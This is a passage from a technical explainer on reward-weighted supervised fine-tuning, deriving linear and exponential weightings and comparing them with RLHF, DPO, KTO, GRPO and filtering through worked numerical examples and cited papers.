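# Reward-weighted supervised fine-tuning: training on observed rewards without a learned reward model

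## Background: RLHF, supervised fine-tuning, and observed versus predicted reward

Reward-weighted supervised fine-tuning is a method for training a generative model, such as a language model or a recommender system, on outputs that users or programs have already scored. Each output's score determines how much it counts in the training loss. The main alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a second model to predict scores, then train the main model to produce outputs with high predicted scores.

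Suppose a company that runs a chat assistant is deciding how to train its next model on ten million responses saved from the past year. Each response is stored with its prompt and one rating from the user who read it. Almost no prompt has two rated responses, and the company cannot find out what last year's users would have thought of a different answer.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) points out that user ratings usually arrive as single records of prompt, response and label, whereas developers traditionally train reward models on pairs of responses to the same prompt. Streaming services collect similar records. In *GenPage* (2026), Wang, Pan and colleagues at Netflix train a homepage generator on examples that each contain a user's context, the page Netflix displayed, and what the user then did with it, such as playing something, giving a thumbs-up or abandoning a title.

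### Policies, logs and supervised fine-tuning

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt x, the probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its m tokens, each conditional on the text before it:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(yₘ|x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution over outputs a policy. A recommender system is also a policy, where x is the user's history and y is the recommended film or the whole page of recommendations.

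The logging policy, πβ, is whatever produced the stored outputs, and it is seldom a single model. The chat company will have changed models several times during the year, and several specialised models have historically assembled Netflix's homepage. *Robust Post-Training for Generative Recommenders* (Chidambaram, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026), which weights each logged example by exp(r/λ), therefore assumes little about the log, treating it as a list of contexts, actions and observed rewards gathered under an unknown policy or mixture of policies.

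Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the outputs in a dataset. With θ for the model's trainable parameters and N examples, the loss is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log πθ(yᵢ|xᵢ)

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) shows that minimising the SFT loss amounts to minimising the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between the source of the data and the policy. SFT therefore trains the model to imitate its data, which is the right aim when experts wrote the data but a doubtful one for a log of ordinary traffic. Suppose the assistant met the same question 100 times and gave a short answer 70 times and a worked explanation 30 times. SFT pushes the new model towards the same 70/30 split, whatever users thought of either answer. Chidambaram and colleagues make this complaint about recommenders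 trained by behaviour cloning, the unweighted imitation of logged behaviour, because it counts an accidental click as much as a film the viewer loved.

An obvious fix is to discard the badly rated examples. Netflix does something like this in GenPage's first training stage, which uses only pages that drew positive feedback. According to Wang and colleagues, this stage still mostly teaches the model to imitate the existing production system, and it does not directly optimise the size of the reward.

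Reward-weighted SFT keeps the size by putting a weight in front of each term:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ w(rᵢ) log πθ(yᵢ|xᵢ)

If 70 short answers and 30 explanations are weighted by their ratings, with a weight of 1 for each short answer and 3 for each explanation, they count as 70 and 90, and the model moves towards giving 44% short answers and 56% explanations. If every weight is 1, the method is the same as ordinary SFT, as *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) also notes.

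### The RLHF pipeline

RLHF involves more steps. A standard example is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The first step was plain SFT on about 13,000 prompts for which hired labellers had written example answers.

Next, labellers ranked responses to a larger set of about 33,000 prompts, four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36. Comparisons are appealing partly because people often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write a good one.

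To get from comparisons to a score, RLHF usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice. It assumes that every response has a hidden numerical reward and that the chance of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 3 about 95%. The reward model r_φ is a neural network, with parameters φ, that developers fit to the comparisons by minimising

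L(φ) = −E[log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l))]

Here E denotes an average over the comparisons, y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model by removing the last layer of an SFT model and training the network to output a single number. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and they shifted the scores to give the labellers' demonstrations an average of zero.

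In a test that split the labellers into groups, reward models correctly predicted the preferences of labellers in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of held-out labellers 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward models did nearly as well as could be expected, at least on the kind of responses the labellers had been ranking.

The last stage used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy, and the adjusted policy writes the next batch. The quantity to maximise is

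E[r_φ(x, y)] − β · KL(πθ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

with y sampled from the current policy. The reference policy π_ref is normally the SFT model, and β sets the price of moving away from it. Ouyang and colleagues charged this price token by token, to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reason at more length: the penalty keeps the policy among outputs on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. No person reads the sampled responses while this loop runs. Fresh human judgement enters only if the developers collect new comparisons on the improved policy and train a new reward model, which the InstructGPT procedure allows for.

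*Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai et al., 2025) explains why RLHF needs a model to predict how people would score outputs. The gradient of expected reward is an average over outputs from the current policy. Each update changes the policy, so new outputs have to be sampled and scored. Paying people to score them at every step would cost far too much.

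RLHF usually updates the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). For each token, PPO divides the token's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, then multiplies this ratio by an "advantage", an estimate of how much better than expected the token turned out to be. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) clips this objective, so that once the ratio leaves the interval from 1−ε to 1+ε in the direction that increases the objective, moving it further brings no additional increase. This makes a single batch less likely to change the policy a lot. Estimating the advantage normally requires another network, the value function.

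Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) doesn't use a value function. It samples a group of outputs for one prompt and computes each advantage as the output's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four outputs with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1 get advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. This approach requires more sampling, and the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt. The rewards can come from a reward model, as in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm, or from a rule-based verifier, as in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026). Zeng and colleagues' description of GRPO as needing no estimated reward model is therefore true only of some uses.

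### What an observed reward is

For reward-weighted SFT, the most important distinction in GenPage is between its reward system and its reward model. The reward system calculates a numerical reward from what a user did with a page that Netflix displayed. A series binge-watched in one night gets a higher reward than a film abandoned after ten minutes, and a title that the user saw and passed over gets a negative reward. The page's reward is the sum over the titles the user saw. The reward model is a neural network that Netflix trained on those sums. It estimates the sum for any page the policy might generate "without showing it to a user", as Wang and colleagues put it. Their reinforcement learning needs the reward model because it has to compare pages that no user has ever opened.

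Observed rewards are N numbers rᵢ, one for each logged pair (xᵢ, yᵢ). A reward model is a function r_φ(x, y) that assigns a value to any pair. Pairs outside the log have no observed reward, so the reward model's values for them are extrapolations. A policy trained to increase those values can exploit their errors.

An "observed" reward is derived from feedback on the specific output being scored, but it is not necessarily the "true" reward. A rating records one user's reaction on one occasion, and people sometimes press thumbs-up for poor reasons. Netflix also computes its reward with a scoring formula, which its engineers tuned with A/B tests (randomised comparisons of live versions) to track long-term satisfaction.

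A reward predicted by a model is still a predicted reward when the model was trained on user feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes models that predict the probability of a thumbs-up on a production chat service. The click is an observed reward, and the probability is a predicted one. The chat company could train a similar model on its ten million ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* tests whether labels on single responses are enough for this. It takes a public dataset of response pairs, discards one response from each pair at random, and trains a reward model on the rest. The model still ranked pairs well enough to suggest that the approach is feasible. So having ratings of single responses, rather than comparisons between pairs, does not rule out RLHF for the company. It has to decide whether to train a reward model on the ratings or use the ratings directly.

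### Neighbouring methods

Several other methods drop the learned reward model, or seem to, and it is easy to run them together with reward-weighted SFT.

**DPO.** Direct preference optimisation trains the policy straight from preference pairs. Its loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with the reward replaced by an expression in the policy itself:

L(θ) = −E[log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l))], where r̂(x, y) = β log(πθ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

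Rafailov and colleagues call r̂ an implicit reward model. Training raises r̂ for the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using a fixed dataset and generating no text. One could compute r̂ for an output outside the dataset, but the loss is computed only on responses in it. The chat company lacks the pairs this method needs. Chidambaram and colleagues raise the same difficulty for recommenders, where feedback comes as scalar scores and overlapping records are too sparse to pair up without reintroducing a reward model.

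Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), introduced by Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" on each output. Its implicit reward is the log-ratio log(πθ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which it compares with a reference point z₀. In the default setting, the loss is 1 − σ(β(log-ratio − z₀)) for a desirable output, and the sign inside σ flips for an undesirable one. The sigmoid flattens at both ends, so examples that the policy already handles easily or gets badly wrong contribute little to the gradient. The reference point represents the policy's overall drift from π_ref. Estimating it properly would require sampling, so KTO instead pairs each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt and averages the log-ratios.

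KTO is a serious candidate for the chat company. Ethayarajh and colleagues used it to train Mistral-7B on only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%, and the model still beat one trained with DPO on the full pairs. The company would have to set a threshold to convert star ratings into binary labels, and might give extreme ratings more weight.

**Online reinforcement learning with a checker.** In mathematics and programming, a program can often judge a model's output. Zeng and colleagues describe how the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 ran generated code against test cases from a programming-exercise site. In a reproduction of that work, a correctly formatted response earned 1 point and a badly formatted one lost 1. The answer itself scored 2 for a full match with the known solution, −1.5 for a partial mismatch, and −2 if it was missing or unreadable. The policy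 keeps producing new solutions and the checker examines each one, so its scores are observed rewards. Unlike last year's users, a checker is available at every training step, though running it takes some computing.

The table compares what the methods do during training. Its last column shows whether an output absent from the original feedback ever receives a reward.

| Method | Feedback format | Learned reward model? | New outputs sampled? | Unrated outputs scored? |
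|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Comparisons or rankings of responses to one prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the reward model |
| DPO | Preferred and rejected response to one prompt | No separate model; implicit in the policy | No | No |
| KTO | One desirable/undesirable label per output | No separate model; implicit in the policy | No | No; mismatched pairs serve only to estimate the reference point |
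| Online RL with a programmatic checker | Checker's score, from tests or a known answer | No | Yes | Yes, by running the checker on each |
| Reward-weighted SFT on observed rewards | One score per logged output | No | No | No |

Two choices define reward-weighted SFT here: the reward is observed, and the data are offline, meaning that no new outputs are generated and rated during training. Reinforcement learning with a checker (or with live users, where a service can run such an experiment) also uses observed rewards without a learned reward model, but the policy generates new outputs during training. DPO and KTO also learn from real judgements on a fixed dataset, but their losses contrast outputs with one another or with a reference point, whereas reward-weighted SFT multiplies an ordinary log-likelihood by a function of a graded score.

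Offline training can also use predicted rewards. *RLHF in an SFT Way* (2025) arrives at a reward-weighted form of fine-tuning, but its reward comes from a model trained on preference pairs. Readers therefore can't tell from the name "reward-weighted fine-tuning" where the reward comes from. The chat company could train a reward model on its ten million ratings, use it to re-score the same ten million responses, and weight by the new scores. The loss would be the same, with r_φ(xᵢ, yᵢ) in place of rᵢ. This might well average out some of the noise in individual ratings. It would also bring the reward model's errors into the weights, though only its errors on responses already in the log, because the procedure doesn't search for new responses.

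## How the reward-weighted training loss is derived

The loss for reward-weighted SFT does not specify the weight w(r). Most work uses either the reward itself, w = r, or its exponential, w = exp(r/λ), where λ is a positive constant called the temperature. Each weight comes from a different approach to raising expected reward using only logged data.

Both derivations use the same small example. Suppose users asked the assistant the same question 100 times, the assistant answered each time with one of four responses, and everyone who saw a given response gave it the same rating.

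| Response | Logged frequency πβ | Reward r |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 2 |
| B | 0.30 | 3 |
| C | 0.15 | 4 |
| D | 0.05 | 5 |

The logging policy earns an average reward of 2.75. If the ratings were fully reliable, the new model should always give response D, but D's rating comes from only five records. In a real log, ratings vary from user to user, so a rare response's top rating is often due to luck. The goal in the exponential derivation is therefore a policy that earns a high reward while staying fairly close to πβ.

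### Exponential weights

For a single context x, the quantity to maximise is

F(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y) − λ · KL(π(·|x) ‖ πβ(·|x))

Chidambaram and colleagues begin with a slightly different problem, in which the KL divergence has to stay under a fixed limit. The temperature λ then appears as the Lagrange multiplier, the price of moving away from the logging policy. Either way, the next step is to write the KL divergence as an average of log-ratios and collect terms:

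F(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) [r(x, y) − λ log(π(y|x)/πβ(y|x))]

F(π) = −λ Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / (πβ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ))]

The expression πβ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) is nearly a probability distribution over responses. It is never negative, but it adds up to

Z(x) = Σ_y πβ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ)

and not to 1. Dividing by this normaliser gives a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = πβ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Substituting π* into the second line for F leaves

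F(π) = λ log Z(x) − λ · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x))

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions match, so F has a single maximum, at π = π*.

In the example with λ = 1, the formula multiplies A's frequency of 0.50 by e² ≈ 7.4 and D's frequency of 0.05 by e⁵ ≈ 148. The four products are 3.69, 6.03, 8.19 and 7.42, which add up to Z = 25.33. Dividing each by 25.33 gives the middle row below.

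| Policy | A | B | C | D | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 2.75 |
| π* at λ = 1 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 3.76 |
| π* at λ = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 4.55 |

At λ = 1, response C remains more likely than D despite its lower rating, because the logging policy gave C three times as often. Halving λ makes D more likely than C. The λ = 1 policy, π*, is a compromise between keeping the logging policy and always answering D. It achieves F = log Z ≈ 3.23, compared with 2.75 for the logging policy and 5 − log 20 ≈ 2.00 for always answering D.

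So far π* is only a formula, and the company needs a network that can write responses to prompts it hasn't seen. The usual way to get one is to choose θ so that πθ is as close as possible to π*, measured by

KL(π* ‖ πθ) = Σ_y π*(y|x) log π*(y|x) − Σ_y π*(y|x) log πθ(y|x)

Training can't change the first sum. Writing out π* in the second gives

−Σ_y π*(y|x) log πθ(y|x) = −Σ_y πβ(y|x) · [exp(r(x, y)/λ)/Z(x)] · log πθ(y|x)

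The right-hand side is an average over responses drawn from the logging policy, and a log is a sample of exactly such responses. Replacing the average with the N logged examples, and leaving out Z(x), produces the training loss:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ exp(rᵢ/λ) log πθ(yᵢ|xᵢ)

This is SFT with weight exp(r/λ). Leaving out Z(x) needs a separate justification, which is weaker than the rest of the derivation.

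The algorithm in Chidambaram and colleagues is short:

1. Take a trained policy πθ, a log of contexts, outputs and rewards, a temperature λ and a learning rate η.
2. For each mini-batch, multiply every example's log-likelihood by exp(rᵢ/λ), average the results and flip the sign.
3. Update the parameters: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).
4. Go through the log a chosen number of times.

In the 100-record log at λ = 1, the 50 copies of A have a total weight of 369, and the five copies of D have a total weight of 742. In a language model, every token of a response gets the same weight, regardless of which sentence the user liked. Chidambaram and colleagues extend the method to sequences of actions by replacing rᵢ with the total reward of the sequence.

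### The same formula as RLHF, with a different anchor

The optimal policy for the RLHF objective has the same form, which Rafailov and colleagues use to derive DPO. It is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r_φ(x, y)/β), where the reference model π_ref replaces πβ and the KL penalty coefficient β replaces λ.

The change of anchor matters in practice because developers choose the reference model, whereas the logging policy is whatever mixture of models the chat company ran last year. If a reference model gave the four responses equal probability, the target probabilities under RLHF with the same rewards and β = 1 would be 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. The last of these, for D, is more than twice its target under reward-weighted SFT at λ = 1. The derivation above also doesn't include the model from which fine-tuning starts. If a company starts from a newer and better model than the ones in its log,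 long training may pull the new model back towards a reweighted version of the old ones.

RLHF also differs from reward-weighted SFT in the direction of the KL divergence it minimises. RLHF raises F directly, with its own anchor and rewards. Since F(π) = λ log Z(x) − λ · KL(π ‖ π*), and the first term does not depend on π, this is equivalent to minimising KL(πθ ‖ π*). This divergence is an average over responses from the current policy, so RLHF has to keep sampling from it as it trains. Reward-weighted SFT minimises KL(π* ‖ πθ), an average over responses from π*, which the weights turn into a weighted average over the logged responses.

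If the network can match π* exactly, minimizing either KL divergence gives π*. Otherwise, the results differ. For example, if a model can give only one response to each prompt, then at λ = 1, KL(πθ ‖ π*) is smallest when the model always answers C, the most probable response under π*. KL(π* ‖ πθ) is infinite for every such model, because each one gives zero probability to responses that have positive probability under π*. Reward-weighted SFT therefore tends to spread probability over everything π* covers, while RLHF tends to concentrate it on part of that range.

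### Why propensity scores drop out

A propensity score is the probability with which the logging policy chose the logged output. Statisticians use these scores to estimate from an old log how a new policy would do:

E_πθ[r] = E_πβ[(πθ(y|x)/πβ(y|x)) · r(x, y)]

To estimate the mean reward of the λ = 0.5 policy this way, the company would have to weight each record of D by 13 (0.65/0.05) and each record of A by about 0.03. It would need πβ(yᵢ|xᵢ) for all ten million records, from models it may have retired. Chidambaram and colleagues consider this hopeless for large recommenders because their production systems are too complicated to model and sometimes nearly deterministic. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that the ratios can be very large even when these probabilities are available, and that PPO and GRPO clip them for this reason.

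The exponential loss uses a different ratio, π*/πβ. Because π* contains πβ as a factor, πβ cancels and the ratio is exp(r/λ)/Z(x). We don't need to know A's propensity of 0.50, because A appears in 50 of the 100 log entries and so contributes 50 terms to the loss.

The direction of the KL divergence makes this possible. In *AWAC*, a method for training robots from earlier data, Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) note that one could fit the network to π* in either direction. KL(πθ ‖ π*) contains log πβ(y|x) for responses generated by the new policy, so it requires a model of the logging policy, whereas KL(π* ‖ πθ) requires only samples. RLHF can use the first direction because its anchor is a network the developers can query. In a simulated running task, Nair and colleagues found that learned models of the logging policy fitted less well as new data arrived, which they think may explain why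 methods that depend on such models improved slowly.

The drawback is that the target of reward-weighted SFT still depends on how often the old system gave each response. In the example, this dependence is the only reason that C ranks above D at λ = 1. Dividing by propensity scores would remove it from the estimate.

### Linear weights as a lower bound

Mukherjee and colleagues reach the simpler weight, w = r, without a KL penalty. They start from the propensity-score identity and write u for the ratio πθ(y|x)/πβ(y|x). For any positive u,

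u ≥ 1 + log u

The two sides are equal at u = 1 and the gap grows in both directions. At u = 2 they are 2 and 1.69, and at u = 13 they are 13 and 3.56. If rewards are never negative, multiplying by r preserves the inequality:

E_πθ[r] = E_πβ[r · u] ≥ E_πβ[r · (1 + log u)]

Expanding log u as log πθ − log πβ splits the right-hand side in two:

E_πβ[r · (1 + log u)] = E_πβ[r log πθ(y|x)] + E_πβ[r · (1 − log πβ(y|x))]

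The last term does not depend on θ, so maximizing the bound means maximizing E_πβ[r log πθ(y|x)], which is the SFT objective with each example weighted by its reward r. The propensity scores appear only in the last term, so they don't need to be calculated.

When rewards are positive, the bound is tight only if πθ and πβ are the same policy. Any policy with a higher bound than the logging policy therefore also has a higher expected reward. However, a policy can have a higher expected reward without having a higher bound, as the four responses show.

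| Policy | Expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Optimum for linear weights (0.36, 0.33, 0.22, 0.09) | 3.04 | 2.88 |
| π* at λ = 1 | 3.76 | 2.21 |
| π* at λ = 0.5 | 4.55 | −1.00 |
| Always D | 5.00 | −∞ |

Under the linear loss, the three best policies rank below the one that produced the log. The objective is conservative because of the slack in an inequality, and no setting adjusts how conservative it is. Mukherjee and colleagues expect the bound to be loose in practice.

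*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) applies the same inequality to a log with the failures removed. If each example kept has a reward of 1 and each one dropped has a reward of 0, the bound becomes the ordinary SFT loss on the remaining data. The paper also shows that the bound loosens as the model moves away from the policy that generated the data, and proposes extra weights, updated during training, to tighten it.

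The two derivations are closely related. Linear weighting is exponential weighting at λ = 1 with log r as the reward, because exp(log r) = r. Since exp(r/λ) is always positive, one can also substitute it for r in the inequality. The exponential loss is then a lower bound on the expected value of exp(r/λ), even when some of the raw rewards are negative. In use, the two weightings differ in how sharply the weight rises with the reward and whether that sharpness can be adjusted.

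### Where the method comes from

Qin and Springenberg trace the reward-weighted objective to Dayan and Hinton (1997) and to Peters and Schaal (2007), whose algorithm is called reward-weighted regression. According to *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), that algorithm samples actions from the current policy, weights each one by its exponentiated return (the discounted total of the rewards that follow), fits a new policy, and repeats with fresh samples.

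Applying linear weights to the four responses once raises the mean reward from 2.75 to 3.04. Deploying the resulting policy, logging its responses and applying the weights again would raise it to 3.35, because the bound is tight again at the start of each round. Offline training is limited to one round. With exponential weights, a lower temperature can in theory make up for this, because two rounds at λ = 1 multiply the original frequencies by exp(2r), the same as one round at λ = 0.5.

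MARWIL, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues published in 2018, applied exponential weights to a fixed set of historical data. Its objective, which *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) restates, multiplies the log-likelihood of each logged action by the exponential of its advantage. Advantage-weighted regression (Peng and colleagues, 2019) and AWAC (Nair and colleagues, 2020) followed. *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (2021) groups all three as exponentially weighted imitation. They differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. Advantage-weighted regression subtracts a learned average from the return, while AWAC trains a critic, a network that predicts how much reward an action will eventually bring.

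Robots need such estimates because each movement affects what happens next. A good critic helps a lot with this. On the simulated running task, Nair and colleagues found that MARWIL and advantage-weighted regression learned about ten times more slowly than methods with critics. When each context gets one response and one reward, there is no later reward to predict, so Chidambaram and colleagues can adapt the robotics method to use the observed reward directly, without a learned reward model.

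### The missing normaliser

Without Z(x), the exponential loss is equivalent, apart from a constant, to minimising

E_x[Z(x) · KL(π*(·|x) ‖ πθ(·|x))]

The loss weights each context's KL divergence in proportion to Z(x). This would be harmless if every context had its own parameters and plenty of records, because training could then bring each divergence to zero regardless of its weight. But a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. When it can't fit all of them perfectly, training prioritizes the prompts with large Z(x), which are those with high rewards.

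Suppose a second question has the same four logged frequencies, but its users rate every response one point lower. The best policy π* is unchanged, yet the loss gives the second question 2.7 times less weight at λ = 1 and 7.4 times less at λ = 0.5.

Omitting Z(x) can skew the model, as an example with two prompts shows. The assistant met both prompts equally often and answered each with equal numbers of short answers and worked explanations. Users of the first prompt rate short answers 5 and explanations 4. Users of the second rate short answers 2 and explanations 3. At λ = 1, π* gives 73% short answers to the first prompt and 27% to the second. If the model is too crude to tell the prompts apart, the fair compromise is 50%, which the loss with Z(x) produces. Without Z(x), the model gives 68% short answers. Both groups' preferences differ by one point, but the model favors the group that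 gave higher ratings overall. A prompt on which every response earned a 5 would be worse still, because it would get the largest possible weight while only training the model to imitate the old system.

Adding the same amount to every reward in a context leaves π* unchanged, so Chidambaram and colleagues argue that the method needs no estimate of each context's average reward. However, this does change the loss they train with, because adding b to a context's rewards multiplies the context's weight by exp(b/λ).

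The chat company can't solve this by normalising within each prompt, because almost every prompt in its log has a single rated response. With one response, the only estimate of Z(x) is that response's own exp(r/λ), and dividing by it makes every weight 1, which is plain SFT. Reward weighting therefore has to rely on comparisons between similar prompts, and the company has to hope that the differences in rating between them reflect the responses and not the moods of different users.

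Peng and colleagues partly correct this imbalance by training a value function V(x) to predict the average reward in a context and using the weight exp((r − V(x))/λ). The question with stingy users then counts as much as the one with generous users. At λ = 1, the four-response question still counts 1.6 times as much as one whose ratings are all equal, which seems sensible because the choice of response matters more for the four-response question. V(x) is a learned predictor, but it depends only on the context, so the policy can't exploit its errors by picking a different response.

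When Peng and colleagues removed V(x), performance dropped noticeably. They consider it one of the two most important parts of their algorithm, along with reusing data from earlier policies. The full method scored 9,136 on the simulated running task, against 1,400 for reward-weighted regression, but the two methods differ in several ways besides V(x). These experiments also trained simulated robots over many rounds, so we don't know how much V(x) would help when training on a log of chat ratings.

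*RLHF in an SFT Way* instead tries to estimate Z(x) itself. Its method, VAR (variational alignment with re-weighting), starts from RLHF's optimum and fits it using KL(π* ‖ πθ), which gives the exponential loss with the normaliser still in it. For each prompt in a batch of B examples, VAR treats all B responses as candidate answers to that prompt:

Ẑ(xᵢ) = (1/B) Σⱼ π_ref(yⱼ|xᵢ) exp(r_φ(xᵢ, yⱼ)/β)

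Each example then gets the weight exp(r_φ(xᵢ, yᵢ)/β)/Ẑ(xᵢ). Most of the pairings match a prompt with a response to a different prompt, such as a tax question with a soup recipe. Users haven't rated these pairs, so VAR scores them with a reward model. A company with only observed ratings couldn't compute these scores. *Reward Alignment Optimization*, by Li, Leng and colleagues, also uses an explicit reward model, but to set exact target probabilities for offline training.

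The reference model would almost never answer one prompt with a response written for another, such as the soup recipe in reply to the tax question, so π_ref(yⱼ|xᵢ) is usually tiny unless j = i. If the formula is taken literally, the prompt's own response therefore dominates the sum in the estimate, the reward cancels, and the weight is roughly B/π_ref(yᵢ|xᵢ). Averaging log-probabilities over tokens would reduce this effect. *RLHF in an SFT Way* justifies the estimate by assuming that the responses in a batch are spread uniformly over all possible responses, which is a strong assumption for a batch of eight.

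Still, *RLHF in an SFT Way* reports an average gain of 7.16% over DPO in its main experiments, which used 8,500 training examples and tested the models on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. For Llama 3.2-1B without prior SFT, the mean reward-model score was 57.4 with VAR and 45.7 with DPO. With prior SFT the scores were closer, at 65.8 and 63.0, and on the 3B model DPO scored slightly higher. These comparisons favour VAR because the same reward model produced both its training weights and the test scores. The result is more convincing because a separate judge, GPT-4o, also favoured VAR. Starting from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1-8B, VAR won 71% of its comparisons, while DPO won 49% of its own.

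VAR and GRPO scored similarly, with 67.3 for VAR and 68.2 for GRPO on Qwen2.5-3B, and 61.5 and 60.3 on Llama 3.2-3B. VAR ran roughly four to five times faster, taking 42 minutes per epoch on Qwen and 37 on Llama, compared with about three hours for GRPO. VAR's reward scores were computed and stored before training.

VAR depends heavily on the quality of those scores. The reward models that go with the original helpfulness and harmlessness training set sometimes scored the preferred response lower than the rejected one. This hurt VAR enough that the experiments used a different dataset instead, along with a reward model designed to correct common biases.

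It is harder to tell how much the normaliser contributed. On a set of knowledge, mathematics and programming benchmarks, batches of 2, 4 and 8 gave average scores of 67.5, 68.3 and 68.4. Estimating Z(x) from eight responses sampled specially for each prompt gave 68.3. The choice of estimate therefore made little difference, but these results don't show what would happen without the normaliser, because all four runs divide by some estimate of Z(x).

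## Choosing the weights: filtered, linear, standardised and exponential

The weight must rise steeply enough with the reward, or the new model will mostly copy the old system. But if it rises too steeply, a handful of records will dominate training, and some of those will have received their high ratings by luck.

The effective sample size is a standard measure of the second problem. It is the number of equally weighted examples that would carry as much information as the weighted dataset:

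n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

If 1,000 examples all have the same weight, n_eff is 1,000, and if 200 of them have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, it is 200. Suppose the chat company has 1,000 records of the four-response question in the same proportions as before: 500 of A (rated 2), 300 of B (rated 3), 150 of C (rated 4) and 50 of D (rated 5). With linear weights, the weights sum to 2,750 and their squares sum to 8,350, so n_eff = 2,750²/8,350 ≈ 906.

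| Rule | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | n_eff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 2.75 | 1,000 |
| Linear, w = r | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 3.04 | 906 |
| Linear, w = r − 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 3.80 | 417 |
| Exponential, λ = 1 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 3.76 | 378 |
| Keep ratings of 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4.25 | 200 |
| Exponential, λ = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 4.55 | 112 |
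| Keep ratings of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5.00 | 50 |

The mean rewards take every rating at face value. The lower n_eff is, the less safe that assumption becomes.

### Keeping only the best outputs

The simplest rule sets a threshold c and discards everything below it:

w(r) = 1 if r ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

Training is then ordinary SFT on a smaller dataset. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* puts several methods in this family, including STaR (2022) and ReST (2023). In these methods, a language model generates its own training data, a filter removes the failures, and SFT on the rest produces a better model, which can generate the next batch. RAFT (2023) is similar and uses a reward model to rank the outputs.

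Filtering does well on the four responses despite being crude. Keeping ratings of 4 and 5 gives a mean reward of 4.25 with an n_eff of 200, while exponential weights reach the same mean at λ ≈ 0.66 with an n_eff of 180. Exponential weights minimise the KL divergence from the logging policy for a given mean reward, which is a different goal from keeping n_eff high. The two methods produce quite different policies. The filtered model gives C 75% of the time and D 25%, because filtering weights all the kept records equally and the old system gave C three times as often as D. The exponential model gives C 32% of the time and D 49%.

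A threshold can also remove whole prompts. If no answer to a hard tax question earned more than a 3, the filtered data contain nothing about that question. Mukherjee and colleagues describe how STaR handles this for problems with known answers. When the model fails, STaR gives it the correct answer, prompts it for reasoning that leads there, and trains it on that reasoning. The chat company can't do this because it has no correct answers to give the model.

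When rewards are only 0 or 1, filtering and linear weighting are the same rule. For thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, every rule with positive weights is set by one number, the ratio of the thumbs-up weight to the thumbs-down weight. Exponential weighting at λ = 0.5 makes this ratio e² ≈ 7.4.

### Linear weights

Mukherjee and colleagues call SFT with w = r "ReFit", short for reward-weighted fine-tuning. Their paper was retitled *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* when it appeared at NeurIPS (2025). ReFit goes through the log once and multiplies each conversation's gradient by its reward. It also works on closed models that customers can fine-tune without being able to change the loss, because they can copy records in proportion to their rewards instead. A record with a reward of 2.3 is included twice with probability 0.7 and three times with probability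 0.3.

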